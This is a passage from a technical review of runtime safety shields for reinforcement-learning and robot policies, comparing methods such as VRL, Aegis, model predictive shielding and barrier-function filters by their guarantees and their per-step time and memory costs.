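where T is a table of numbers that combines the dynamics with the chosen controller. Multiplying these tables together gives the set of states that the system can reach at each step. The program tries different schedules until it finds one whose reachable sets contain no unsafe states. At runtime, the shield accepts the policy's command if every state that could follow lies in the corresponding verified region or among the initial states.

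With 896 state variables, T has about 800,000 entries, while a degree-4 polynomial would have 27 billion terms. Xiong and Jagannathan verified a system of this size in an average of 49 minutes, but one twice as large exceeded their one-hour limit. They also compared their method with the original VRL tool on 20 systems, and VRL found no verified controller within an hour on 13 of them.

This limits the method's generality. The guarantee covers only 500 or 1,000 steps. Nonlinear systems have to be approximated by linear ones, with a noise range wide enough to include the approximation error. The largest system consists of 32 slightly shifted copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, which may well be easier than a single machine with 896 variables that all affect one another.

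### Finite-state shields

Another type of shield uses a model with a finite number of states and commands. Könighofer and colleagues explain it with a drone that flies over a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. The drone chooses a direction, but the wind may push it into a neighbouring cell instead. To get an absolute guarantee, the method treats the wind as an opponent in a game.

The program first marks every cell with a building as dangerous. It then marks any cell where the wind can push the drone into a dangerous cell whichever direction the drone chooses. It repeats this until it finds no more cells to mark. The unmarked cells form S, and the shield allows any direction that keeps the drone in S whatever the wind does. This finds the largest possible S for the model, so the shield forbids a direction only if the wind could then push the drone into a cell where it can no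 longer be sure of avoiding the buildings.

The computation time is proportional to the size of the model, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states. If each variable has ten possible values, nine variables give a billion states and 18 give a billion billion.

Engineers can shrink the model by leaving out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the computation needed to build the shield then does not depend on those parts of the system. But the simplified model must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real system can do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that connects shields to standard training programs, and describes building the model as the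 main remaining task for users.

For a system with continuous states, one option is to divide the state space into cells. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this automatically. It stores the allowed commands for each cell, then merges neighbouring cells with the same commands to save memory. To find which cells a command can lead to, it simulates the system from a regular pattern of points in each cell. With four points per variable, a cell needs 16 simulations for two variables and about 69 billion for 18. The method gives an absolute guarantee only if the tool finds every possible transition, and simulation can miss rare ones, so Brorholt and colleagues suggest checking the finished shield with statistical tests.

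### Shields that allow some risk

Absolute safety may be impossible if, for example, a sensor can always fail. Finite-state shields can then work with probabilities. The tool of Pranger and Könighofer calculates a risk for every combination of a state s and a command a:

risk(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest possible risk from s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The shield allows a command if its risk is below a chosen threshold. If no command meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one.

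This makes the guarantee less independent of the policy, because the formula assumes that the system will behave as safely as possible after the current command, while the policy may take another risk at the next step. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, a threshold of 10%, and a choice at each step between a safe command and one that causes an accident with probability 10%. The shield allows the risky command every time, because the policy could choose the safe one at every later step. A policy that always chooses the risky command has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

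A shield can limit the total risk by tracking the risks the policy has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares several designs for Markov decision processes, the standard models with such probabilities. Shields without memory were often considerably more restrictive than those with it. In the worst case, the extra memory grows in proportion to the number of state-command combinations.

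### When the model is wrong

Every shield relies on its prediction of the next state. In the one-variable system from earlier, the deviation x is assumed to grow by 10% per step and the backup can correct it by at most 2, which makes the interval from −20 to 20 invariant. If the deviation actually grows by 15%, then at x = 20 the backup can only bring the next value to 23 − 2 = 21, which is outside the interval, and x keeps growing from there.

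A shield can allow for a limited error by using a smaller set. If an unknown disturbance of up to 0.5 can affect each step, the interval from −15 to 15 is invariant, because 1.1 × 15 − 2 + 0.5 = 15. The policy must then stay within an interval a quarter smaller than it could use without the disturbance. VRL handles bounded disturbances this way, such as the unknown road curvature in its lane-keeping benchmark.

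The shield also needs the correct current state. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the camera software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the shield makes its prediction for an empty road.

### When no safe command exists

In the proof, the shield always has a safe replacement, because the system is in S and b works everywhere in S. Some shields use a list of requirements instead of an invariant set. When a command violates one of the requirements, a solver looks for another command that meets them all, but there may not be one. Suppose a robot must not hit a wall and must not return to a place it has just left. At the end of a narrow corridor, it cannot obey both rules.

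Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check for such situations before deployment. A set of requirements is realizable if, for every possible observation and record of past events, at least one command satisfies all of them. They call a shield with this property a proper shield. If the check fails, engineers have to change the robot, the requirements or the situations in which it operates.

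Earlier methods could check this for finite sets of states and commands. Kim and colleagues extend the check to continuous ones, so the solver can also choose the safe command closest to the one the policy proposed. In general, no algorithm is guaranteed to finish such a check when the requirements refer to past values without limit. Kim and colleagues therefore restrict the requirements to those for which the current state and command determine all the relevant next values. These include rules such as "do not return to this area for the next ten steps".

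The method was tested on a robot that navigates among unknown obstacles using a laser scanner. The unshielded policy reached its goal in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. A proper shield guarantees that the robot always has a command that meets the requirements. The requirements must still describe safety correctly, and the check assumes that the relevant part of the robot's dynamics is known and deterministic.

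### Simulating the backup instead

Model predictive shielding avoids calculating S in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) starts with a small invariant set, such as the states in which a car is stationary. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can bring the system from that state to the small set within N steps without passing through an unsafe state. At each step, the shield predicts the next state under the policy's command and simulates the backup controller from there to check whether that state is recoverable. If it is, the shield accepts the command.

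The same proof applies if S is the set of recoverable states. These states are all safe, and Bastani assumes that the system starts in the small set. If the system follows the backup for one step from a recoverable state, the rest of the simulated route still leads to the small set, so the next state is recoverable too. The shield doesn't need a formula for S because it only has to test one state at a time.

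In the one-variable system, the small set can be the interval from −5 to 5. If x = 19 and the policy outputs −1, the next value is 19.9, and the simulated backup needs 53 steps to reach the small set from there. A shield that simulates 100 steps accepts the command, but one that simulates only 20 rejects it, even though it is safe. If the policy outputs 0 instead, the next value is 20.9, and both shields reject the command because the simulated deviation grows until it leaves the safe set. Shortening the simulation therefore keeps the shield safe but makes it reject more commands that are safe.

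This approach is well suited to changing surroundings because the shield includes any new obstacle in its next simulation. A set calculated in advance would need extra state variables for the positions of all possible obstacles.

The part of the backup that steers towards the small set does not need a proof and can even be another neural network, because the shield checks each of its routes before relying on it. If this network steers poorly, fewer states are recoverable and the shield intervenes more often, but the system stays safe.

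The small set does need a proof. This is trivial for a stationary car but harder for a balanced pole, which falls at the slightest disturbance. For the cart and pole, Bastani used a linear controller near the upright position and, as in VRL, used sums of squares to prove that a region around that position is invariant. The calculation again grows with the number of state variables. Bastani also replaced the true dynamics with a polynomial approximation, so the proof strictly applies only to the approximation.

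In simulation, the shielded cart and pole stayed safe in every run. The unshielded policy was also safe over 200 steps, the length of its training runs, but almost never over 1,000. A shield that used only the small set, without simulating a route back to it, was safe too, but the cart barely moved.

Bastani's guarantee has no time limit, but it requires known, deterministic dynamics and accurate information about obstacles. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the method to random disturbances with a known distribution. Li and Bastani estimate from sampled runs how far the disturbances can push the system off its planned route, so their guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

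A cautious backup can also prevent the system from completing its task. If the policy heads for an obstacle, a backup that only brakes will stop the robot in front of it, even if there is plenty of room to go round. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) adds a planner that looks a few steps ahead for a better route. The planner may use only recoverable states, so the proof still applies. If it finds no route, the ordinary backup takes over. On 13 benchmarks, this shield intervened 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding. The computation grows exponentially with the number of steps the planner looks ahead, but Banerjee and colleagues found that a fairly small number was enough in practice.

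## What did the shield tests on policies reported to have up to seven million neurons find?

At every step, VRL's shield predicts the next state and evaluates a polynomial at that state, which can have thousands of terms. Aegis, the method of Shi and colleagues, instead compares the policy's command with that of a simple backup controller. The shield sends the policy's command if the two are close enough, and the backup's command otherwise.

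Shi and colleagues tested Aegis on four systems in 2024 and extended the tests to eight in 2025. Aegis prevented every violation and used less time and memory than VRL. These results support only limited conclusions because the policies are probably much smaller than reported, and the proof covers the backup controller on its own, not the combination of backup and policy.

### How Aegis builds a shield

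For a system with state variables x₁ to xₙ, an Aegis shield has the form:

K = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ

send K if |c − K| > λ; otherwise send c

Here c is the policy's command and K is the backup's. Aegis has to find the coefficients θ and the threshold λ.

It begins by approximating the dynamics f with a linear formula. For this it needs only to observe how the system responds to chosen states and commands. It shifts one variable up and down by a tiny amount ε from a starting state s₀ and calculates the slope:

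(f(s₀ + ε) − f(s₀ − ε)) / 2ε

The slopes for the state variables form a table A and those for the commands form a table B, giving the model f(s, c) ≈ As + Bc. In the textbook pendulum, gravity acts in proportion to the sine of the angle, and a linear model taken near upright replaces the sine with the angle. This overestimates gravity's effect by 2% at 20 degrees and by 57% at 90 degrees.

To find the backup's coefficients, Aegis starts with the linear-quadratic regulator, which minimises a total cost over all future steps. The cost penalises both distance from the target and large commands, with weights that the user chooses. It doesn't include the safety limits, so the resulting controller may still let the system swing too far.

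Aegis therefore computes the controller's maximal output admissible set, which contains every state from which the controller keeps the system within its limits forever. As a small example, take a robot on a track with position p and velocity v, which must stay between −10 and 10. At each step, p increases by v, and v increases by the command c. If the backup uses c = −0.5v, the velocity halves at every step, and the robot travels v + 0.5v + 0.25v + … = 2v in total. The admissible set is then:

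−10 ≤ p ≤ 10 and −10 ≤ p + 2v ≤ 10

These two conditions cover all future steps. If the robot may start at p = 8 with v = 1.5, then p + 2v = 11, so this initial state is a counterexample. A stronger backup, c = −0.75v, reduces the total distance from 2v to 1.33v, so the robot travels only 2 more units and never passes 10.

Aegis makes such adjustments automatically. It computes the admissible set by linear programming, searches for an initial state outside it, changes the coefficients, and repeats this until the set includes every initial state. For the pendulum, the first counterexample was a corner of the set of initial states. The final backup's command at that corner is only 2.4% stronger than the original one.

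The last number to find is the threshold λ. Aegis tries out thresholds in simulated runs of the policy and backup together, and chooses the one that gives the lowest value of:

log(V + 1) − V* / (I + 1)

V is the number of safety violations, I is the number of interventions, and V* is the number of necessary interventions (those that prevented a violation). Each trial is slow because it requires many simulated runs, so Aegis uses Bayesian optimisation to limit the number of trials. This technique fits a curve with margins of uncertainty to the scores so far, tries the threshold with the greatest expected improvement, and updates the curve.

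The finished shield for the pendulum, with angle η and angular velocity ω, is:

K = −1.91256926η + 0.98893131ω

send K if |c − K| > 0.21988415; otherwise send c

If η and ω are both 0.1, for example, K is about −0.092, and the shield accepts any command between −0.312 and 0.128. The check takes two multiplications, an addition, a subtraction and a comparison, while a single VRL polynomial for the pendulum can have 15 terms.

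Shi and colleagues also tried to simplify VRL by limiting its polynomial to degree 1, but VRL then found no shield. This is unsurprising because the pendulum's safe set has limits in every direction. In two dimensions, a linear inequality describes everything on one side of a straight line, which always includes unsafe states.

### Results on eight systems

The eight systems are a quadcopter, a four-car platoon, and two versions each of the pendulum, the cart and pole, and the self-driving car. The second version of the self-driving car, for example, must stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line instead of 2. Shi and colleagues simulated each system 1,000 times from random initial states, for 5,000 steps per run, and repeated each experiment ten times.

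| System | Unsafe runs without shield | Time overhead, VRL / Aegis | Memory overhead, VRL / Aegis | Interventions, VRL / Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 1.38 / 0.60 s | 1.98 / 0.53 MB | 296 / 232 |
| Pendulum 1 | 41 | 2.07 / 0.71 s | 4.05 / 0.76 MB | 50 / 45 |
| Pendulum 2 | 166 | 2.45 / 1.12 s | 6.70 / 0.76 MB | 211 / 120 |
| Cart and pole 1 | 47 | 2.81 / 1.31 s | 1.49 / 0.58 MB | 1,941 / 1,133 |
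| Cart and pole 2 | 96 | 1.93 / 1.48 s | 1.48 / 0.79 MB | 826 / 690 |
| Self-driving car 1 | 35 | 2.45 / 1.82 s | 3.13 / 0.57 MB | 147 / 127 |
| Self-driving car 2 | 60 | 3.48 / 1.04 s | 4.76 / 0.55 MB | 292 / 139 |
| Four-car platoon | 7 | 5.47 / 2.16 s | 3.13 / 2.28 MB | 18 / 17 |
| Average | 79 | 2.76 / 1.28 s | 3.34 / 0.85 MB | 473 / 313 |

On average, 7.9% of runs were unsafe without a shield, and none were unsafe with either shield. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs with no unsafe behavior are still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%.

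Aegis had lower overhead and fewer interventions than VRL on every system. It intervened 313 times on average, or about once every 16,000 steps. The two cart-and-pole systems account for nearly three quarters of the total, but the comparison hardly changes without them, with averages of 169 interventions for VRL and 113 for Aegis. On the four systems in the first version of the paper, the share of interventions that were necessary was also 9.9% higher with Aegis.

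The intervention counts depend partly on which VRL shield is used for comparison. For a pendulum with the same number of unsafe runs as the first one here, Zhu and colleagues reported 414 interventions by VRL, compared with 50 here. VRL's search is partly random and the settings may differ, so repeating the search can produce a different shield. That variation could be larger than the difference between the two methods.

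The first version of the paper reports time overhead as a percentage of the original running time, averaging 5.0% for Aegis and 10.5% for VRL, while the later version reports it in seconds. For the quadcopter, 5.3% became 0.60 seconds and 12.1% became 1.38 seconds, and both pairs imply that the unprotected system ran for about 11 seconds. The same calculation gives about 17 seconds for the pendulum, 27 for the cart and pole, and 33 for the car, so the two versions appear to report the same measurements in different units. The later version does not clearly state how many steps its seconds cover. If they cover all 1,000 runs instead of one, the overhead per step is a thousand times smaller.

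Building a shield took an average of 112 seconds with Aegis and 337 with VRL.

As with VRL, the backups are slower on their own. When Shi and colleagues replaced the policies with the linear backups, the average number of steps to settle rose from 13.3 to 23.6.

### The cart and pole with a larger policy

Shi and colleagues conclude that Aegis's synthesis time stays stable as policies grow, while VRL's climbs. Most comparisons between their policies cannot test this, because the physical system changes along with the policy. In the first version of the paper, for example, Aegis took 43 seconds for the self-driving car and 118 seconds for the cart and pole, although both policies had the same reported size. The pendulum took 85 seconds with a policy supposedly ten times as large.

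The two cart-and-pole systems are a better test because they differ mainly in the size of the policy:

| Measurement | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported neurons | 0.7 million | 7 million |
| Synthesis, Aegis | 118 s | 222 s |
| Synthesis, VRL | 395 s | 503 s |
| Time overhead, Aegis | 1.31 s | 1.48 s |
| Time overhead, VRL | 2.81 s | 1.93 s |
| Memory overhead, Aegis | 0.58 MB | 0.79 MB |
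| Memory overhead, VRL | 1.49 MB | 1.48 MB |

Aegis is still much faster than VRL, but the results for this pair of policies do not support the conclusion that it scales better. With the larger policy, Aegis took 104 seconds longer (an 88% increase) and VRL took 108 seconds longer (a 27% increase).

Aegis's synthesis time should depend on the policy, because tuning the threshold requires running the policy many times. The backup's coefficients and admissible set depend only on the linear model. It is hard to tell how steeply the time rises with policy size, because the reported sizes are doubtful. If the time spent running the policy is proportional to its size and nothing else changes, we can estimate the increase. If the second policy is ten times as large as the first, running the first accounts for about 12 of the 118 seconds. If it is only 2.5 times as large, running the first accounts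 for about 70 seconds. Synthesis for a policy a thousand times the size of the first would then take about three hours in the first case and 19 in the second. Either would be practical, but we can't tell from the measurements which estimate is closer.

The cart and pole has four state variables, so its shield consists of four coefficients and a threshold. These five numbers take up 40 bytes in double precision, whatever the size of the policy. The measured overhead of 0.58 and 0.79 megabytes must therefore come almost entirely from the surrounding program. VRL's time overhead fell with the larger policy, which suggests that something other than policy size also differs between the two versions.

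### The backup is proved safe, but the threshold is not

The earlier proof for shields works because the shield checks that every accepted command leads to a state in the backup's invariant set. Aegis doesn't check this. Its admissible set comes with a proof that the backup keeps the linear model safe if the backup is in control from the start. But the shield lets the policy give other commands, as long as each is within λ of the backup's. A series of these could take the system out of the admissible set, where the backup may no longer be able to keep it safe.

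The only evidence that this doesn't happen comes from the simulated runs used to tune and test the threshold. The chosen thresholds had no violations in the reported tests, but the tuning formula, in which lower scores are better, can give a better score to a threshold that allows a violation. For example, a threshold that leads to 99 interventions, 20 of them necessary, and no violations scores −0.20. One that leads to 99 interventions, all of them necessary, and one violation scores 0.69 − 0.99 = −0.30, using natural logarithms.

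Shi and colleagues left two other shielding methods, Xiong and Jagannathan's and robust model predictive shielding, out of their comparison because both occasionally let unsafe commands pass. A tuned threshold could also let unsafe commands pass.

The tests also measured how much each part of Aegis contributes. With the unrefined linear-quadratic regulator as the backup, an average of 43 runs in 1,000 were unsafe. With the refined backup but randomly chosen thresholds, 117 were unsafe. The random thresholds also doubled the number of interventions, to 642, and tripled the time overhead, to 3.99 seconds.

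The figure of 117 unsafe runs is higher than the 79 with no shield. With a threshold of zero, the backup would always be in control, and it has been proven safe. With a very large threshold, the shield would never intervene, and 79 runs would be unsafe. So on at least some of the systems, thresholds in between must have made matters worse than having no shield. This can happen because switching between two controllers may take the system to states that neither would reach alone, so a verified backup is not enough to make a shield safe.

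### How to choose a threshold with a proof

A system with one variable shows how to repair this. Let the next state be x + c, and let the backup use K = −0.5x, which halves x at every step. Write w for c − K, the gap that the shield measures. The next state x′ is then:

x′ = x + K + w = 0.5x + w

The system must stay between −1 and 1, and may start anywhere in that range. If the gap is never more than 0.5 in either direction, then

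|x′| ≤ 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1

so the next state is safe too, and so is every state after it. A threshold of 0.5 is safe with any policy whatsoever.

A threshold of 0.7 does not guarantee safety. If the policy's command is always 0.7 above the backup's, the shield accepts it at both steps, and the system moves from 0 to 0.7 and then to 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05, which is unsafe.

Simulation could easily miss this problem. Suppose a policy normally agrees with the backup but, on a random one in 10,000 steps, gives a command 0.7 too high. Once the system has settled near zero, a single error takes it to 0.7, and it is back at 0.35 one step later. A violation requires two errors in a row, which happens about once in 100 million steps, so 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps would probably contain none. With a threshold of 0.7, the shield would never intervene. With 0.5, it would intervene about 500 times, but none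 of those interventions would be needed to prevent a violation. The tuning formula would therefore give both thresholds a score of zero, leaving Aegis no basis for choosing the safe one.

If the backup multiplies x by a factor a between 0 and 1, and the limit is r, the largest provable threshold is (1 − a)r. A backup that brings the system back faster therefore gives the policy more freedom.

Control engineers use the same argument for more complicated systems. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, sends the first command of the plan and then plans again. This takes a lot of computation, so engineers sometimes train a neural network to imitate it. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) describes how to keep the original controller's guarantees by first designing it to tolerate any error in its commands up to a chosen bound. If the network's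 commands always stay within that bound of the controller's, the network is safe and stable too. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) states as a corollary that the system then always remains in the set of states for which the original controller has a valid plan.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, give an explicit limit on how far command errors can push the system off its plan. Suppose that each command is wrong by at most ε, that changing a command by one unit changes the next state by at most L, and that a difference between two states can grow by a factor of at most M per step. After n steps, the deviation is at most:

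Lε × (1 + M + M² + … + Mⁿ⁻¹)

The controller keeps its planned states at least this far inside the limits. In the one-variable example, L is 1 and, with the backup included in the system, M is 0.5. The sum approaches 2, so the deviation is at most 2ε. Setting this equal to the limit of 1 gives ε = 0.5, the same threshold as before. If M were 1.1, the deviation could reach almost 16ε after ten steps, and ε would have to be below about 0.063. Alsmeier and colleagues warn that for long plans the required margin can become so large that no valid plan remains.

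Guaranteeing a small error through training requires examples throughout the state space. If the network matches the controller exactly at each example, and the difference between them can grow by at most 10 per unit of distance, an error bound of 0.1 requires an example within 0.01 of every state. When each state variable ranges from 0 to 1, that takes 50⁴, or 6.25 million, examples for four variables and about 4 × 10³⁰ for 18. The chemical reactor used to test the training method has four. A shield needs no such examples, which is an important advantage for a large policy. It measures the gap between the policy's command and the backup controller's at each step, and replaces the policy's command if the gap is too large. The bound then holds for a policy of any size, even one that was never trained to imitate the backup.

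But a provable threshold can reject many safe commands. At x = −1 in the example, the backup's command is 0.5. If the policy's command is 1.4, the gap is 0.9, so a shield with a threshold of 0.5 rejects it, even though the next state would be 0.4, well within the limits. A shield that checks whether the predicted state is between −1 and 1, as in the Simplex design, would accept the command.

In general, if a threshold is provably safe for some set of states, every command it accepts keeps the system in that set. A shield that checks the predicted state against the same set accepts all of those commands and possibly more. So when Aegis intervenes less often than VRL, either its threshold is too loose to be proven safe or VRL's polynomial describes too small a set. The second explanation is plausible because Aegis computes the largest admissible set for its backup, while VRL accepts any polynomial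 that meets its conditions.

Aegis could also combine the two approaches. The admissible set is invariant under the backup, since a state from which the system stays safe forever can only lead to another such state. The shield could predict the next state with the linear model and use the linear inequalities that Aegis has already computed to check whether that state lies in the set. For the robot on the track, that would mean checking two pairs of limits. The earlier proof would then apply to the linear model without a tuned threshold. The check would take more computation than a single comparison, especially if the set has many inequalities, but it would still involve no polynomials.

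### Convex limits and near-linear dynamics

Shi and colleagues state two restrictions on the systems that Aegis can handle. The first is that the safe set must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two safe states never passes through an unsafe one. Limits on speed, acceleration or joint angle usually meet this condition. A room with a pillar in the middle doesn't, because a straight line between safe positions on either side can pass through the pillar. Aegis cannot handle such a room because it computes the admissible set by linear programming, which requires all the linear limits to hold at once. Shi and colleagues note that VRL has the same restriction.

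The second requirement is that the dynamics must be close to linear. The paper checked this by running each system for 5,000 steps with the real dynamics and with the linear model, then comparing the states. The average error was about 0.00000003, and the paper concludes that any effect on the shields is probably negligible.

This average may be too reassuring. The systems settle in about 13 steps on average, so they spend more than 99% of each run close to their target, where almost any smooth system behaves linearly. The proof also requires the model to be accurate at the edges of the safe set, where the systems spend at most the first few steps. The largest error in those steps would be a better test.

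A provable threshold can allow for a known model error. In the one-variable example, the gap and the model's prediction error together must not exceed 0.5, so if the prediction can be wrong by up to 0.1, the threshold must drop to 0.4. With an error of 0.5, the threshold would be zero and the backup would always be in control. This could be a serious problem for a walking robot, whose dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground.

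## What does runtime protection cost in time and memory at each control step?

Building a shield can take minutes or hours, but it happens once, before deployment. Checking a command is much faster, but the shield must do it at every control step. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that verifying a policy in advance took over two hours on average, but that the heavy overhead of shielding came from calling the shield before each decision. Network verifiers use gigabytes of GPU memory, but only before deployment, since the verifier does not run on the robot.

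The average time for a step is:

average time = P + C + q × R

The slowest control step can take P + C + R, where P is the maximum time the policy takes to compute a command, C is the maximum time to check it, and R is the maximum time to find a replacement when the shield intervenes. A real-time controller has to meet its deadline even on that step. Suppose a check takes 1 millisecond on 99 steps out of 100 and 101 milliseconds on the other one. The average check takes 2 milliseconds, but a controller with a 10-millisecond time step would miss its deadline about once a second.

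A slow policy doesn't have to make the system unsafe. If its command is late, the shield can treat it as rejected and send the backup's command instead. Safety then depends on the backup meeting the deadline, and the backup doesn't get slower as the policy grows.

### Counting operations

A dense policy does one multiplication and one addition per weight, so computing a command takes about two operations per parameter. A policy with 49,000 parameters needs about 98,000 operations, and one with 7 million parameters (not neurons) needs about 14 million. The linear check that Aegis uses for the pendulum, which has two state variables, needs about five operations, or 0.005% of the smaller policy's arithmetic and 0.00004% of the larger one's. The check's share falls as the policy grows because its operation count doesn't depend on the policy's size.

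Some formulas are longer, such as VRL's degree-4 polynomial for the oscillator with 18 state variables, which can have 7,315 terms. At up to five operations per term, evaluating it takes about 37,000 operations, or 15% of what a policy with 121,362 parameters needs.

For the policies on current robots, the check is an even smaller share of the computation. A transformer uses most of its weights once for every piece of image or text it processes, and there are often hundreds of pieces, so a policy with 4.14 billion parameters can need trillions of operations per call.

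### Why measured overheads are larger

Shi and colleagues reported an average overhead of 5% for Aegis, although by this count it should be too small to measure. Operation counts leave out work such as calling functions, fetching values from memory and converting them between formats.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, a simple shield for a corridor with 15 states handles about 2,700 commands per second, or one every 0.37 milliseconds. A processor that does a billion operations per second could do 370,000 in that time, but the check needs only a few, so nearly all the time must go to the simulator, which the measurement includes, and to the surrounding Python program.

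Fixed overheads like these matter most when the policy is small. At the same speed, 98,000 operations take about 0.1 milliseconds, so a fixed overhead of 0.01 milliseconds per check adds 10% to the computation time. With 14 million operations, the same overhead adds less than 0.1%.

The policy's own running time also depends on its implementation as well as its size. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), a robot policy took 515.4 milliseconds per call on one GPU. Compiling the code and caching some repeated inputs cut this to 282.5 milliseconds, with almost no change in the output. A speedup like this nearly doubles a shield's overhead relative to the policy, even though the shield's running time is unchanged.

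### Formulas

Evaluating a formula takes the same number of operations at every step, so its worst-case time should be close to its average. But the formula needs the current state as input, and obtaining that state may take much longer than evaluating the formula.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a small network estimates whether the robot can stay safe in less than half a millisecond. Its input comes from a vision-language model, which takes about 42 milliseconds to process the camera images and the written safety rule. Including another small network that supplies a replacement command, the total is 43 milliseconds, within the 50 available at 20 commands per second. The estimate comes from training and is not a proof.

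### Tables and probabilistic shields

A finite-state shield can store its outputs in a table. Looking up an entry takes about the same time in a large table as in a small one, but the table grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 100 cells per variable and one byte per cell, two variables need 10 kilobytes, four need 100 megabytes and six need a terabyte. Merging cells, as Uppaal Coshy does, makes the table smaller.

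*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* reports the time and memory used by several shield designs on four models with between 15 and 87,000 states. All the shields start from a table of the lowest possible accident risk from each state, which takes less than a second to compute. The classical shield allows only commands that don't raise this risk. The optimistic shield also keeps a running total of the extra risk the policy has taken. The other two shields store sequences of past states and commands already found safe to allow. At each step, they solve a small linear program to check whether the new command is covered.

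| Shield | Time per command, with simulator | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.35–0.46 ms | 1–11 MB |
| Optimistic | 0.42–0.66 ms | 2–10 MB |
| Built in advance from recorded runs | 0.45–0.61 ms | 40–391 MB |
| Built during operation | 0.6–1.5 ms | 72–432 MB |

The number of states has little effect on speed. The classical shield took 0.37 milliseconds per command with 15 states and 0.46 milliseconds with 87,000. For the shields that store past sequences, memory use does not consistently rise with the number of states. The one built during operation used 432 megabytes on a drone model with 1,859 states but 99 megabytes on the 87,000-state version.

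The extra cost can buy the policy a lot of freedom. In the 87,000-state model, with the accident probability limited to 20%, the classical shield allowed 16% of the commands from a policy that ignored safety. The shield built during operation allowed 73% and still guaranteed the limit. (The optimistic shield is cheap, but it does not guarantee the limit.)

Longer runs make this shield slower because it has longer sequences to store and compare. On the smaller drone model, it handled 2,200 commands per second when runs lasted 10 steps and about 300 when they lasted 200, which is less than 4 milliseconds per command. These are averages over a million commands, including the updates the shield makes between runs, so they don't measure how long the slowest command took.

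### Barrier-function filters

The shields above accept or reject a command. A barrier-function filter instead looks for the closest command that is safe. It uses a function h of the state, such as the distance to an obstacle, that must never become negative. At each step it solves:

minimise |u − c|², subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Here c is the policy's command, u is the command the filter sends, and α is a positive constant. The constraint lets h fall quickly when h is large but only slowly when h is close to zero.

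Suppose a gripper is 5 centimetres from a glass and α = 10 per second. The filter limits its speed towards the glass to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 metres per second. If the policy outputs 0.3, the filter changes nothing, and if it outputs 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.5. If the filter runs every 50 milliseconds, a gripper moving at the limit covers half the remaining distance before each update, which then halves the limit, so it never reaches the glass. If the filter ran only every 200 milliseconds, the gripper could move 10 centimetres between updates and would hit the glass. The usual proof for these filters assumes continuous updates, so a slow filter can lose its guarantee.

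With one variable, the answer is the smaller of two speeds. A robot arm can move in more ways and may have several obstacles to avoid, so the filter needs a solver for a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a filter for vision-language-action policies. The filter is called AEGIS, but it is unrelated to the Aegis of Shi and colleagues or the backup-reflex project of the same name. A vision-language model picks out the most dangerous obstacle at the start of the task, and the filter encloses that obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids. Keeping the ellipsoids apart takes one linear constraint and 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 1/47 of the policy's time.

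Two later filters do more at each step. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) protects the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks a moving obstacle. Its optimization program has 21 unknowns: six for the command and three for each ellipsoid. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects only the gripper but tracks every object in the scene. It uses the policy's internal activations to identify the object the policy is reaching for, and does not treat that object as an obstacle.

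| Filter | Solving the program | Other work per step | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0.356 ms | obstacle located once, at the start | about 17 ms per step |
| Agarwal | 2.2 ms (99th percentile) | a few ms for tracking, every fifth step | 177 ms per 10 commands |
| Park and colleagues | 11.4 ms (average) | about 38 ms, mostly for perception | 243 ms per 8 commands |

All three tests used a version of the π0.5 policy but ran on different computers, so the times are not directly comparable. As with other shields, the policy's size does not affect the optimisation problem.

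Perception again takes most of the time when the filter must track moving objects. In Park and colleagues' system, detecting the objects in the image takes 19.3 milliseconds and locating them in space takes another 9.1. The complete filter averages 49.3 milliseconds against a time step of 50, which is too close to show that every step meets the deadline. The policy takes another 30 milliseconds per command, so the system can meet the 50-millisecond step only if the filter and policy run in parallel.

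Agarwal reports the 99th percentile, which is more informative than an average. Even so, at 20 commands per second, one check in 100, or one every five seconds, may take longer than 2.2 milliseconds. The filter runs on the CPU because a check takes less time than handing a task to the GPU. It runs ten times for each call to the policy because it checks every command against the robot's latest position. Ten checks take up to about 22 milliseconds, which is 6% of the original policy's 343 milliseconds per call and 12% of the faster version's 177.

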